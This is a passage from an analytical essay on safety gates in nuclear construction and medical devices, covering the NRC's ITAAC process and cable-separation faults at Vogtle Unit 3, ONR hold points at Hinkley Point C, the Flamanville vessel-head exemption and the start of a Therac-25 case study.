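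Boeing and the FAA worked out what the 737 MAX needed to fly again while it was grounded. At Vogtle, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the acceptance criteria into the licence in 2012, before builders poured the first concrete for the reactor. Southern Nuclear could not load fuel until the NRC had found that the finished plant met all of them.

### A licence with conditions

Under the older American licensing process, which still exists, a utility gets a permit to build a reactor and applies separately for a licence to run it. It can therefore spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in the 1980s and never ran it commercially.

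A *combined licence* covers both building and operating, so debate over what counts as safe enough takes place before construction. In exchange, Congress added a condition to the Atomic Energy Act in 1992. The NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure Verification Process* (2018), a set of instructions for the agency's reviewers, explains that the NRC must find that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence before it operates. The industry calls these inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria ITAAC. Each ITAAC sets out a promise about the design, the check that the company must perform, and the result that counts as a pass.

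Unit 3's licence originally had 875 ITAAC, 819 from the standard AP1000 design and 56 specific to the site. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, the total had fallen to 398 by July 2022 because the agency had approved licence amendments that changed some items, merged others and removed duplicates. The number of items is therefore a poor measure of how strict the gate is, since merging two items leaves just as much to check.

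### From a finished item to permission to load fuel

The NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* sets out fixed dates for the process, counted back from the day the company plans to start loading fuel.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| As the company finishes each item | Company | Sends a closure notice |
| After a closure notice, until the final finding | Company | Reports new information that materially changes the basis for closing the item |
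| At least 270 days before fuel loading | Company | Tells the NRC the planned date |
| 225 days before | Company | Explains how it will complete every unfinished item |
| About 210 days before | NRC | Announces the intended operation, which gives the public 60 days to request a hearing |
| After the last item | Company | Sends an "All ITAAC Complete" notice |
| Before fuel loading | NRC | Finds, under 10 CFR 52.103(g), that the plant meets all the criteria |

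In a closure notice, the company has to summarise its method and results well enough for an informed reader to understand why it considers the item complete. A reviewer at the NRC compares the notice with the licence, confirms that the company performed every required activity, and checks that the agency has finished its own planned inspections and has no unresolved findings against the item. If the licence requires an inspection and an analysis, and the company did only the inspection, the reviewer rejects the notice.

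The NRC reviewed every closure notice for Unit 3 in this way. These reviews checked the company's account, and the NRC told reviewers not to try to verify the work themselves. Verifying the work was the job of NRC inspectors, who targeted about 37% of the items, or roughly 150. Staff had scored each item by how much assurance they would gain from inspecting it. For the other 250 or so, the NRC relied on the company's notices and on its own general inspections of how the company managed quality.

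The notice due at 225 days is mainly for outsiders who may want a hearing. To get one, they have to make an initial case that the plant does not or will not meet a criterion, and that this would matter for safety. That is hard to do before a test has happened, so the notice must describe the procedures the company plans to use. The NRC did not have to review these notices but did so at Southern Nuclear's request, which let them settle disagreements about what a criterion meant before the company ran the test.

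The duty to report later changes deals with the problem of a repair that undoes an earlier pass. The company must send a new notice in any of five situations:

- The original notice contained a material error or omission.
- The company will check a repair in a significantly different way from the original test.
- An engineering change materially affects whether the plant meets the criterion.
- There are additional things to verify.
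- Something else the company does materially changes the basis for closing the item.

Ordinary maintenance doesn't require a new notice if the company repeats the original check afterwards. Under industry guidance, companies should alert the NRC within seven days of discovering a problem, or within 24 hours if they have already sent the all-complete notice. Unit 3 needed post-closure notices for only three items.

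After the final finding, the ITAAC stop being legal requirements, and the operating limits in the licence take effect. There is no partial pass. The law does allow the NRC to authorise interim operation while a hearing on the criteria is still going on, if it has reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected. (British regulators divide the decision among several hold points, which "Passing a hold point at Hinkley Point C with work still open" describes.)

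### Item 812

An AP1000 has four separate sets of safety-related electrical equipment, called *divisions*, so that a fault in one leaves the others working. The protection system compares signals from all four before it shuts the reactor down. Some communication cables have to run between divisions, and a fire that burned certain groups of cables could disrupt the comparison.

Item 812 in Unit 3's licence covers this danger. The company must route and separate the cables so that the voting logic "is not defeated by the loss of any single raceway or fire area". A raceway is a tray or pipe that carries cables. The same wording appears in Southern Nuclear's October 2021 letter to the NRC, *SNC Position and Additional Information for the Final Significance Determination*. The criterion has no number in it, but an inspector can test it by tracing the installed cables and checking on paper whether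 the voting would still work after the loss of any one raceway or fire area.

Southern Nuclear sent its closure notice for item 812 on 14 December 2020. The following summer, NRC inspectors reviewed the evidence file behind the notice to see how well the company had tracked and corrected open problems, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021). Item 812 was not among the three items that later needed a post-closure notice.

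In the same weeks, however, Southern Nuclear's staff were discovering that crews had put other safety cables too close together all over the plant.

### Loose nuts on the battery racks

The first recorded sign of trouble was in the racks that hold Unit 3's safety batteries. A *condition report*, the nuclear industry's usual name for a deficiency report, was filed on 28 July 2020 because spring nuts on six racks did not sit properly in their metal channels. A second report in September listed broken seals, loose threaded connections and cross braces that did not follow the manufacturer's specifications.

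Southern Nuclear finished its root-cause investigation on 11 December. It blamed the planning of the work, because the instructions for fitting nuts and braces were too general to build or inspect from. The investigators also found that staff had seen several of these faults earlier but had treated them as "work-in-progress" and corrected them without writing condition reports.

Correcting mistakes without reporting them hid a pattern from Vogtle's managers, whereas the missing removal record for the Alaska Airlines door plug hid one job from an inspector. If ten crews each correct the same mistake five times without a report, the company has no record of the fifty mistakes, and nobody asks why they keep happening. Each unreported fix is still easy to defend, because tightening a loose nut in a half-finished rack takes an electrician less time than filling in a form, and unfinished work is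 bound to have something wrong with it.

Federal rules require the reports. Criterion XVI of the NRC's quality requirements for nuclear plants (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) requires a company to promptly identify and correct any "condition adverse to quality", which includes failures, defects and departures from requirements. If the condition is significant, the company must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, document all of this and report it to management. Southern Nuclear's own procedure required everyone on site to report such conditions promptly. However, the written instructions for quality-control inspections, in which people check finished work they did not install, contained no step for recording faults in work still under way.

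### Fifty-seven reports and a stop-work order

In November and December 2020, staff walked through the plant to check the distance between cables and wrote 57 condition reports. Safety cables must be kept apart from cables in other safety divisions and from ordinary cables, so that a short circuit or fire in one doesn't damage its backup. The plant's safety analysis took the required separation from IEEE 384, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

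Southern Nuclear declared an adverse trend on 22 December and began a full root-cause investigation on 25 January 2021. Its quality-assurance department had identified a related problem, in which crews fitting ordinary equipment were interfering with safety equipment next to it. The department named this its top concern in December but did not issue a formal finding until 12 March, after more examples in January and February. The NRC later criticised the company for not asking why the finding had taken so long.

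The company issued a stop-work order on 18 March 2021 without an instruction from the NRC, nearly eight months after the first report on the battery racks. Southern Nuclear also described a site-wide stand-down that month, in which it reminded workers of the quality requirements. Construction had resumed by June with temporary measures meant to prevent new faults, before the company had found the full extent of the problem.

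The root-cause investigation, which ended on 28 April, found about 600 cable separation faults across 22 systems. It attributed the faults to a culture in which "standards were not being followed or enforced" and leaders did not consistently correct workers. In 26 work packages, quality control had inspected and approved the final installation without noticing the faults, in some cases as early as November 2019.

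Calculating a miss rate from the 26 cases would require knowing how many packages quality control had inspected. Southern Nuclear pointed out that only about 22% of the work it sampled had completed that inspection, so inspectors might still have caught many of the 600 faults. But the company also found that electricians, field engineers, supervisors and quality-control staff had all been unable to find or understand some of the design requirements. Installers and inspectors could therefore miss the same faults, a problem described under "How many faults get through".

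### Sixteen cabinets outside the criteria

On 20 April 2021, eight days before the company finished its investigation, NRC inspectors looked inside two switchgear cabinets for the reactor's coolant pumps. They found safety cables tied together with ordinary ones, although the specification required at least an inch between them. Southern Nuclear then checked all eight pump cabinets and all eight cabinets that cut power to the control rods to shut the reactor down, and found separation faults in every one.

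These faults worried the NRC more than the others, because the same installation mistake ran through all four divisions.

Yet the NRC classed the cabinet faults as having no effect on any ITAAC. Southern Nuclear's search had concentrated on cable separation that the ITAAC covered, and the inspectors concluded that the search was too narrow. The company formally extended it to panels and cabinets only on 6 July, after the NRC's special inspection. The fault with the highest preliminary rating was therefore outside the 398 criteria, and inspectors caught it through the general duty in Appendix B to follow the plant's specifications. A company preparing for a list of checks has good reason to concentrate on the listed items, so a gate with good written criteria still needs inspectors who are free to look beyond them.

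### The special inspection

The NRC authorised a *special inspection* on 1 June 2021. It uses such inspections for significant events that routine inspections don't cover well enough. One reason it gave was that the company had stopped work over problems it did not fully understand. The inspectors examined the plant and its records from 21 June to 2 July.

On 25 June, during the inspection, Southern Nuclear notified the NRC of a significant breakdown in its quality-assurance programme, as 10 CFR 50.55(e) requires builders to do. The notification also covered poor control of its measuring and test equipment. The NRC opened a *construction deficiency report* to track the case. These reports are much rarer than condition reports, which anyone on site can write about something as minor as a loose bolt and which the company handles itself.

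The inspectors also found a weakness in the root-cause investigation. Staff had looked for similar cases at other plants over the previous five years, but their only search term for cable separation was "IEEE 384". They therefore missed both a 1985 NRC notice about the same kind of fault at American plants under construction and a case discovered in 2015 at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

### The ruling of November 2021

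The NRC grades construction findings by colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. In August 2021 it gave a preliminary white to the failure to identify and correct faults promptly. It gave the finding on the cabinets a preliminary "greater than green", meaning it had ruled out green but had not yet chosen a higher grade.

Southern Nuclear argued that both were green and were really a single problem. It had found separation faults in only about 7% of some 10,000 raceway segments. It calculated that the cabinet faults would raise the yearly chance of reactor core damage by 8 in a billion, or 12 in a billion on the most pessimistic assumptions. The line between green and white was 1 in a million. The company described its result as several orders of magnitude below that line. It is about two, which is still a large margin.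 Cables that are too close together do no harm unless one of them fails, and the company expected that to be rare.

The NRC rated both findings white in its final decision of 17 November 2021, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021). It kept them separate because they involved violations of different rules and because the company had discovered one and NRC inspectors the other. The agency replied that the 7% figure covered only separation faults found by the end of April and left out the faults in the raceway supports.

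The agency partly accepted the company's argument about the cabinets. Its standard method gave a yellow rating but assumed that the affected systems had already failed, so the agency treated yellow as an upper limit. It did not lower the rating to green because it was unsure how often cables fail, whether one cause could disable several divisions, and whether the company had considered every safety function that the faults might affect. The agency settled on white, which was reasonable. The company's calculations may well have been right for the faults it knew about, but it had just shown that its inspection records were not a reliable way to find all of them.

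### Repair and release

Crews went through the reactor's main buildings room by room. They started with what they could easily reach, and later put up scaffolding and lifted the covers off cable trays. Where cables ran too close together in open air, the new design details used insulating tape and clamps to hold the cables apart. Quality control then inspected the repairs again. The NRC checked whether the design changes had gone through the same controls as the original design, and found that one drawing did not properly explain how to use the tape. In a separate finding, it faulted the company for having no process for quality control to verify that crews had dealt with every separation fault inside a panel.

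The company also required crews to sign for each step as they finished it, required inspection forms to state exactly what the inspector had looked at, and taught new staff when to write a condition report. It was slow to apply these lessons at Unit 4 next door, where NRC inspectors found wrongly fitted nuts like those in Unit 3.

Southern Nuclear told the NRC on 15 February 2022 that it was ready for a follow-up inspection, which took place from 21 to 25 March. By then it had completed another root-cause investigation, this time into the two white findings, and concluded that the project's leaders had failed to fully apply Appendix B to the installation of safety-related electrical equipment. The company had blamed work planning in December 2020 and the construction organisation's culture in April 2021, so with each investigation it placed the cause higher up.

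The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* reports that the agency closed both findings, judging that the "completed or planned" actions were enough. One of the planned actions was the programme to prevent the problem from recurring, and the company would review its effectiveness three and six months after finishing it. The programme was unfinished in late March, so the six-month review could not take place before late September.

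Southern Nuclear notified the NRC on 29 July 2022 that all 398 criteria had been met, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. The agency needed only five days because it had reviewed the closure notices as they arrived over the years. The company had to show that the plant met every criterion before loading fuel, but evidence that its managers had changed their habits could come later. That is defensible for a plant that the same crews will not keep rebuilding, but less so with Unit 4 still under construction.

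### What the gate caught and what it cost

NRC inspectors made 121 findings during Unit 3's construction. According to the NRC, 64 of them related to an ITAAC, and all of those were green. If the company had not corrected the separation faults, they could have affected 24 ITAAC.

Southern Nuclear's own staff discovered most of the cable faults, and NRC inspectors found the problems with the cabinets during construction, more than a year before the final finding. The gate was only partly responsible for these discoveries, but it gave Southern Nuclear a firm reason to finish the repairs, because the company could not load fuel until it had dealt with the faults that affected the ITAAC. Throughout 2021, the NRC could say that the faults posed no immediate danger because there was no fuel in the reactor. Rewiring safety cabinets is also much easier before a plant is radioactive and selling electricity.

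The cost is harder to estimate because the project had so many other troubles. Unit 3 was one of the first American reactors built in decades, Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 while leading construction, and the pandemic reduced the workforce in 2020. The owners originally expected Unit 3 to run by 2016, so the project was already more than four years late when the company stopped work in March 2021, and the cables did not cause that earlier delay.

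ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reported that in 2021 an outside monitor, Donald Grace, estimated a further delay of seven to nine months for each unit. That would have moved Unit 3 from November 2021 to the summer of 2022 or later. His estimate covered the whole project, not just the cable repairs. Unit 3 started commercial service 20 months after November 2021. Even if the cables had caused all 20 months, they would account for only about a quarter of the total delay, and their true share must be smaller because the reactor also had problems during start-up, including a vibrating pipe and a worn seal in the generator.

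The company would have had to fix the cables sooner or later, so most of the repair cost cannot be attributed to the gate. The gate did keep the plant idle for longer, because the repairs and paperwork had to be finished before fuel could be loaded. In February 2022, Georgia Power postponed Unit 3 by another three to six months, partly because inspection records were missing or incomplete. Some of the equipment those records should have covered may have been sound, but the company could not prove it.

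The case for stopping work in March 2021 is strong. Southern Nuclear did not know how many cables were in the wrong place, and its inspectors had approved some of the faulty work. The delay produced a reliable account of what the crews had built, without which nobody could have calculated the risk. On the company's own figures, the cabinet faults would have added a chance of about one in two million of core damage over 60 years of operation. Months of delay to a plant that cost over $30 billion would be a very expensive way to remove that risk alone, but the calculation covered only the cabinets and assumed that the company knew what was wrong with them. The case for every later month spent on missing records is weaker, because the NRC could in principle have accepted other evidence for equipment of little importance to safety.

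### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and license reactors faster. So far the changes have left the ITAAC process in place. The NRC's public description of the process, updated in August 2026, still includes the closure notices, the 225-day notice and the final finding.

The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule in force since 15 May 2026, loosened the procedure for the hearings that the agency must hold on certain licence applications even if nobody objects. These are separate from ITAAC hearings on whether a finished reactor meets its criteria, which take place only if someone requests one and makes an adequate case.

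The reforms could still change how much checking supports the finding. In 2026 the NRC proposed focusing its construction oversight on the most safety-significant systems. At Vogtle it already inspected only a little over a third of the items, and with a narrower focus it would rely more on the company's own account of the work. Whether that is wise depends on how well the agency can predict which systems matter. It would probably have kept inspecting the reactor-shutdown cabinets under any sensible ranking, but such a reform seems likely to drop checks on details like the loose nuts on the battery racks, which were the earliest warning.

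The agency cannot abolish the finding itself by changing its rules, because Congress put it in the Atomic Energy Act. A developer can avoid ITAAC by using the older route with two separate approvals, but then it must obtain an operating licence later. The next large American reactors may well use combined licences. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in March 2026 the NRC outlined ways to speed up licensing at sites that already have them, including sites for the AP1000. A builder that uses one of those licences will also have to meet its ITAAC.

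## Passing a hold point at Hinkley Point C with work still open

Hinkley Point C is a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, south-west England. It will have two EPRs, large pressurised-water reactors of French design. NNB GenCo, a subsidiary of the French utility EDF, holds the site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it.

At Vogtle, the NRC made one all-or-nothing finding before fuel loading, while ONR makes a series of smaller decisions throughout construction. ONR can let the company begin the next stage with some items still open, as it did for the steel vessel that will hold the first reactor's core. Whether such a gate still protects people depends on which items stay open and what happens if one of them reveals a problem.

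### Who can stop the work

British nuclear site licences share a set of numbered conditions. Condition 19 covers building and installing new plant, and condition 21 covers *commissioning*, the testing that shows whether finished plant works. Both require the company to write down how it will control the work and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. ONR may then require its consent before the company moves from one stage to the next.

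*LC21*, an ONR guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, quotes the other duties in condition 21. The company must appoint qualified people to witness and assess the tests, and keep full records of the results. Before it operates the plant, it needs a safety case that takes account of modifications made since construction began.

The company chooses its own hold points. NNB GenCo put them where badly planned or badly executed work would sharply raise the risk to nuclear safety. Its board approves the release of *primary* hold points, such as the first concrete for the slab under the reactor, while *secondary* ones need only a director. ONR then picks the hold points it wants to control as well. Its reports on two earlier ones, ONR (2018) and ONR (2022), describe three ways of doing so:

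- A *consent* under condition 19(4) uses a power that the licence gives ONR directly.
- An *agreement* under condition 19(1) uses a power that ONR derives from the company's own written arrangements.
- *Flexible permissioning* also relies on those arrangements, but ONR gives its decision without a licence instrument.

A *licence instrument* is the signed document with which ONR imposes or lifts a restriction. In July 2023, ONR used instrument 525 to bar NNB GenCo from starting to install the first reactor vessel without ONR's consent. ONR gave that consent in instrument 529. The company's own hold point also stayed in force, so the work needed a release from both ONR and the company.

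### Why ONR wanted a say in a lift

The vessel is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. Hold point 2.2.11 applied from when the vessel left its store on the site. The plan was to drive it to the fuel building, lift it outside with a gantry crane, slide it through to the reactor building on Teflon rails, turn it upright and lower it onto a steel ring in the reactor pit.

According to ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the risks of this operation would probably not have justified a licence instrument. Someone could have been hurt, or the crew could have dropped the vessel or hit something with it, but no nuclear fuel was present.

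ONR wanted control because the safety case relies on evidence that the steel vessel will not fail. The safety case doesn't analyse what would happen if the vessel burst, because nobody could show that the consequences would be tolerable. The company therefore has to go well beyond the ordinary design code in its work on materials, manufacturing, inspection and analysis. When the vessel left the factory of its French manufacturer, Framatome, in November 2022, some of that evidence was still missing. The factory had a history of quality shortfalls, and Japan Steel Works, a supplier of forgings, had irregularities in its manufacturing records. ONR also wanted to publish the basis for its confidence in the vessel, and a formal consent comes with a published report.

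An earlier attempt to put a gate here had partly failed. In 2018 ONR chose to control hold point 2.2.10, the arrival of the first major reactor component, because of quality problems at Framatome. Everyone expected that component to be the vessel. NNB GenCo then changed the order of deliveries, and the first to arrive was a pump casing, a single casting from an Italian foundry about which nobody had raised concerns. ONR admitted that its intent "will not be fully met". Nobody had broken a rule, but ONR had tied its gate to whichever component arrived first, although its concern was quality at Framatome. It responded by adding separate decisions for six later deliveries, including the vessel's release from the factory.

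### From the evidence to the consent

NNB GenCo first defined what would count as ready in a *management expectations document*. It had eleven themes and 26 expectations, ranging from the safety case to the design of the lifting gear. The company revised the document on the advice of its Nuclear Safety Committee and settled on a version in October 2023, nine months before anyone judged the evidence against it.

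The case for the vessel was in a *summary evidence document*. For each requirement, the company had to show either that it had met the requirement or that the work was far enough along to go ahead. It also had to list the gaps in its evidence, state the risk each gap posed to the safety case and say what work remained. Listing the gaps is useful because a reviewer can easily overlook a missing argument, whereas they can find a weak one by reading it.

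The company's *hold point panel* examined the evidence in July and August 2024. It agreed to release the hold point once the company had finished a list of remaining actions. An ONR specialist sat in on the second meeting and reported that the panel had challenged the evidence effectively.

The company's *internal nuclear regulator*, a team within NNB GenCo that is separate from the project staff, then did its own review and required three more actions before the lift. The Nuclear Safety Committee, which advises the company, considered the matter for 90 minutes on 25 September, and all its members supported releasing the hold point.

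NNB GenCo applied to ONR in October. ONR's structural specialists had by then written their own judgment on each technical point left over from the factory. The site inspector had looked at the cranes, the building and the control of work, and a security specialist at the plans for guarding the vessel. (Reviews between stages at an AI company come up in "How OpenAI stopped and restarted training in 2026".)

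These layers are only partly independent of each other. The panel, the internal regulator and the committee all belong to the company or advise it, and they worked largely from the same evidence. If a forging record was false and nobody had noticed, all three would probably have missed it, for the reason given under "How many faults get through". ONR's account of the panel and committee meetings is mostly about whether they were thorough and well run. Still, the committee got the criteria revised and the internal regulator added actions, which is better evidence of a working review than a unanimous vote.

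NNB GenCo and ONR both investigated the irregularities at Japan Steel Works. The work included independent tests, which were the check most likely to catch a false forging record.

### What stayed open

ONR's report groups the unfinished work by where it came from. The vessel had 20 open points when it left the factory. Years earlier, ONR's assessment of the EPR design had produced 64 findings that the company was supposed to deal with by the time it installed the vessel. ONR had also raised nine *regulatory issues* about the vessel's structure since 2018. A regulatory issue is anything that might put the company out of compliance.

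| Kind of item | Total | Still open at consent | When it must close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open points from the factory release | 20 | 6 | Before hot functional testing |
| Findings from the design assessment | 64 | 15 | At later milestones agreed with ONR |
| Regulatory issues about the vessel's structure | 9 | 1 | After installation, no date stated |
| New regulatory issue from this assessment | 1 | 1 | After installation, no date stated |
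| Company commitments, most from before the 2012 licence | 7 | 0 | Closed |

*Hot functional testing* heats the reactor's circuits to working temperature and pressure before any fuel goes in. The structural inspector accepted the six open points because the remaining work had no bearing on the decision to install the vessel and would mostly further confirm that it was sound. This test makes physical sense as a deadline because an empty, cold vessel can't burst or release radioactivity, however poor its steel, and operating conditions begin only with the test.

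The 15 design findings stayed open because the work that would settle them now comes later in the schedule. Installation had seemed the right milestone when ONR set their deadlines. ONR agreed to move the deadlines and was satisfied that the company had closed the other 49 findings.

Both regulatory issues concern the *safe ends*, short pieces that the factory welds to the vessel's nozzles so that welders on site don't have to join two different metals. ONR wants better evidence of how much tension the safe ends' metal can take. While assessing the request, it found a shortfall in how the company had dealt with the cumulative risk to the safe ends. It rated this shortfall at level 4, the lowest of its four levels, and decided that neither issue had to be closed before installation.

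One other open issue, however, was relevant to the lift. ONR had criticised how NNB GenCo monitored lifting operations on the site, and the issue was still open when the company asked to lift a 500-tonne reactor vessel. The site inspector accepted this because the company had made significant progress and would supervise this lift more closely. That was reasonable, and the company had already done several difficult lifts at Hinkley, including the reactor building's dome. But the judgment relied on people being diligent on the day, which is weaker support for going ahead than the fact that an empty vessel cannot burst.

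NNB GenCo treated its own unfinished actions more strictly. It had 12 when it applied, and it had to close them all before the vessel left its store, with signatures from the panel's chair, the head of internal regulation and the manager of the hold point. The company planned to do this in the last four weeks before the move. ONR intended to hold back its licence instrument until about a week before the move so that it could monitor the company's progress in closing them.

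These 12 actions were not a conditional release in the sense used here, because the work could not start without them. Their weakness is that the panel voted before it saw the results. In October 2018, before the first concrete was poured under the reactor, the panel agreed to release that hold point with five of 57 expectations still open. Nine days later, the hold point's manager told ONR that all five were closed. Nine days may well have been enough, but the last items on such a list are closed when the crew and equipment are ready to start and the fewest people are checking.

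### Sound engineering or a weaker gate

Requiring all work to be finished before each stage would be foolish, because some evidence comes only from later work and waiting for irrelevant paperwork doesn't improve safety. Too strict a rule also tempts people to mark items as closed when they aren't. An honest list of open items at least lets the next reviewer know where to look.

The danger is that unfinished work is deferred faster than anyone completes it. At the hold point for the pump casing, ONR deferred four of the six design findings due. It moved three findings about forgings to the installation of the vessel, which was sensible because the casing was not a forging. At the vessel's installation, it deferred 15 of 64 findings. Each deferral has a good explanation, and ONR considers the explanations one at a time in its reports.

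Small risks add up. If each of the six open points had an independent 2% chance of a bad result, the chance of at least one bad result would be about 11%. Including the 15 findings and the two regulatory issues on the same terms would raise it to about 37%. The 2% is invented and some of the items may overlap, but finding each item acceptable by itself does not show that the whole list is acceptable. ONR evidently knows this, since the new issue about the safe ends concerned cumulative risk. ONR also tells inspectors, in its guide to condition 21, to look for active management of "aggregated concessions".

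The same guide is stricter about commissioning than ONR was about installation. Under the guide, inspectors should establish that the company resolves and closes technical queries and deviations that arise during commissioning before it starts the next stage. That makes sense because by then the plant is hot, under pressure or about to receive fuel.

A deferred item therefore needs to pass three tests. It must be harmless during the next stage, someone must still be able to fix it afterwards, and a later gate must stop the project if the result is bad. ONR's case for the six open points is strong on the first test but weaker on the second, because replacing the vessel would be enormously expensive after the crew has lowered it into the pit and welded the pipes to it. ONR dealt with this by asking for confidence that the remaining work was unlikely to undermine the safety case. If that confidence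 proves wrong, safety depends on the third test, which another EPR has already faced.

### The vessel head at Flamanville

Flamanville 3 is an EPR in Normandy that EDF connected to the grid at the end of 2024, 12 years late. According to World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head*, in April 2015 the manufacturer, now called Framatome, disclosed an anomaly in the composition of the steel in the reactor vessel's bottom and head (its lid). By then the vessel was already in the reactor building.

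Framatome tested the steel, and experts advised the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, on the results. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*, ASN concluded that both parts were strong enough for their purpose, even in an accident. But the parts did not meet the rules on technical qualification, so on 9 October 2018 ASN allowed them under a legal exemption.

ASN let EDF keep the bottom permanently if it carried out extra periodic inspections, which is a waiver. Nobody had shown that such inspections were possible for the head, so ASN allowed its use only until 31 December 2024, which is a conditional release. EDF ordered a new head.

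The reactor was due to start in late 2019, but by 2023 EDF was planning for early 2024. The deadline for the head would then have interrupted the reactor's first period of operation, which EDF expected to last 15 to 18 months. Framatome asked for more time. ASN's *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) moved the deadline from a fixed date to the shutdown for the first complete requalification of the reactor's primary circuit.

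ASN had real arguments for letting the reactor start with the existing head. It had found no mechanism that could quickly create a defect in the head or make one grow. It expected the head to be in use for about 18 months, compared with about four years under the 2018 decision. A special shutdown to replace the head would have added a risky stop and restart during the start-up tests. Replacing it before start-up would have delayed the reactor by about a year.

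Waiting also had disadvantages. ASN estimated that changing the head after operation would add 200 person-millisieverts to the workers' collective radiation dose, about as much as replacing other large parts of the primary circuit. The old head would also become radioactive waste. ASN's *Consultation 2023.03.21* summarises 177 public comments on the draft decision, of which 121 were in favour and 43 against. Opponents raised replacing the head before start-up in 25 comments. ASN did not change the draft.

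The 18 months became about 25. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 3 September 2024 and reached full power only in December 2025. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* reported that EDF planned to begin the shutdown on 26 September 2026, almost 21 months after the original deadline. The head's time in use is still well below the four years that ASN had accepted in 2018, so the delay alone does not show that the head became unsafe. But when a regulator replaces a fixed date with an event, the event can also be delayed. Here, a separate rule limited the delay by requiring the first full inspection to begin within 30 months of fuel loading.

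ASN's successor, ASNR, authorised the replacement on 22 April 2026 in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339 du président de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2026). EDF had applied in July 2024. The new head reached the site by mid-June, and EDF will fit it during the shutdown, which should last 350 days, until September 2027. On 1 October, while EDF was still shutting the reactor down, a faulty boron meter set off the safeguard systems, according to *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026). ASNR said that the situation was stable and the incident had not affected the public or the environment.

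Global Chance (2018), a French association of experts critical of the nuclear industry, argued that ASN should have rejected the parts because they did not meet the qualification rules, and that EDF had installed the vessel despite warnings. Laponche and Labrousse (2026), in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, argue that the steel has to be impeccable, not just "adequate", because the safety case assumes the vessel will not break and provides nothing to limit the consequences if it does.

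A test programme and an expert review went against the critics on the safety of the steel, but their point about the order of events is harder to answer. The exemption exists for cases of "particular difficulty", and in 2023 ASN cited the year's delay as one reason for finding that the difficulty remained. Every month of construction makes a replacement more difficult, so a company that carries on building strengthens its own case for an exemption, even if everyone acts in good faith.

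Still, the authority has so far kept its requirement to fit a new vessel head, although the work is late. EDF has bought the replacement, which weighs nearly 100 tonnes. The bottom of the vessel has the same anomaly as the old head but will stay, because replacing it would mean removing the whole vessel.

Hinkley's position is better in two respects. Most of its open items still need confirmation, whereas the French parts had failed a requirement. Its main deadline also comes before fuel loading, so a bad result would be very expensive, but nobody would have to handle a radioactive component. The deadline could be firmer, though. In its 2025 report, ONR leaves progress on the six open points to routine oversight. Condition 21 lets ONR forbid the start of hot functional testing without its consent, and ONR could require the six points to be closed before it consents.

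## The Therac-25, restarted before the cause was known

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of the six died from the effects.

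At Hinkley Point C, ONR could let work continue with items still open because an empty reactor vessel can't burst. A radiotherapy machine has no equivalent safe stage, because it treats patients as soon as it returns to use. Hospitals repeatedly returned the Therac-25 to use after tests that had not found the fault. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

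Electrons reach only shallow tumours. For deeper ones, the machine fires a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which produces X-rays. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path, either the target or the magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. The turntable's third position holds a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam should never be on in that position.

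The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to block the beam if something was wrong. AECL omitted many of these from the Therac-25 and relied on software, most of it written by one programmer. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

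### Six overdoses

| Accident | What AECL concluded | What changed | Why machines stayed in use or returned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The suspected fault was impossible | Nothing | Nobody accepted that an accident had happened |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A position switch had probably failed | The switches and some software | AECL said the new design was far safer |
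| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | The machine could not have caused the injury | Nothing | The hospital believed AECL |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | Perhaps an electric shock | Nothing | Tests found no electrical fault |
| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | Fast typing exposed a software fault | Hospitals disabled one key | AECL said this made treatment possible |
| Yakima, 17 January 1987 | A different software fault | Extensive changes to hardware and software | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AECL's plan |

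In Marietta, a woman told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had absorbed 15,000 to 20,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Its engineers called back three days later to say no, and nobody investigated. AECL later told the FDA that the hospital had never reported the incident, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

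Operators had little reason to suspect the machine, because it stopped so often over trivial problems. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, mentions a clinic that saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a serious fault the machine went into "treatment suspend", and the operator had to enter everything again. After a supposedly minor one it went into "treatment pause", and the operator could continue by pressing P. The pause was a weak safety gate because it was so easy to cancel and was nearly always a false alarm.

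### Hamilton and the factor of 100,000

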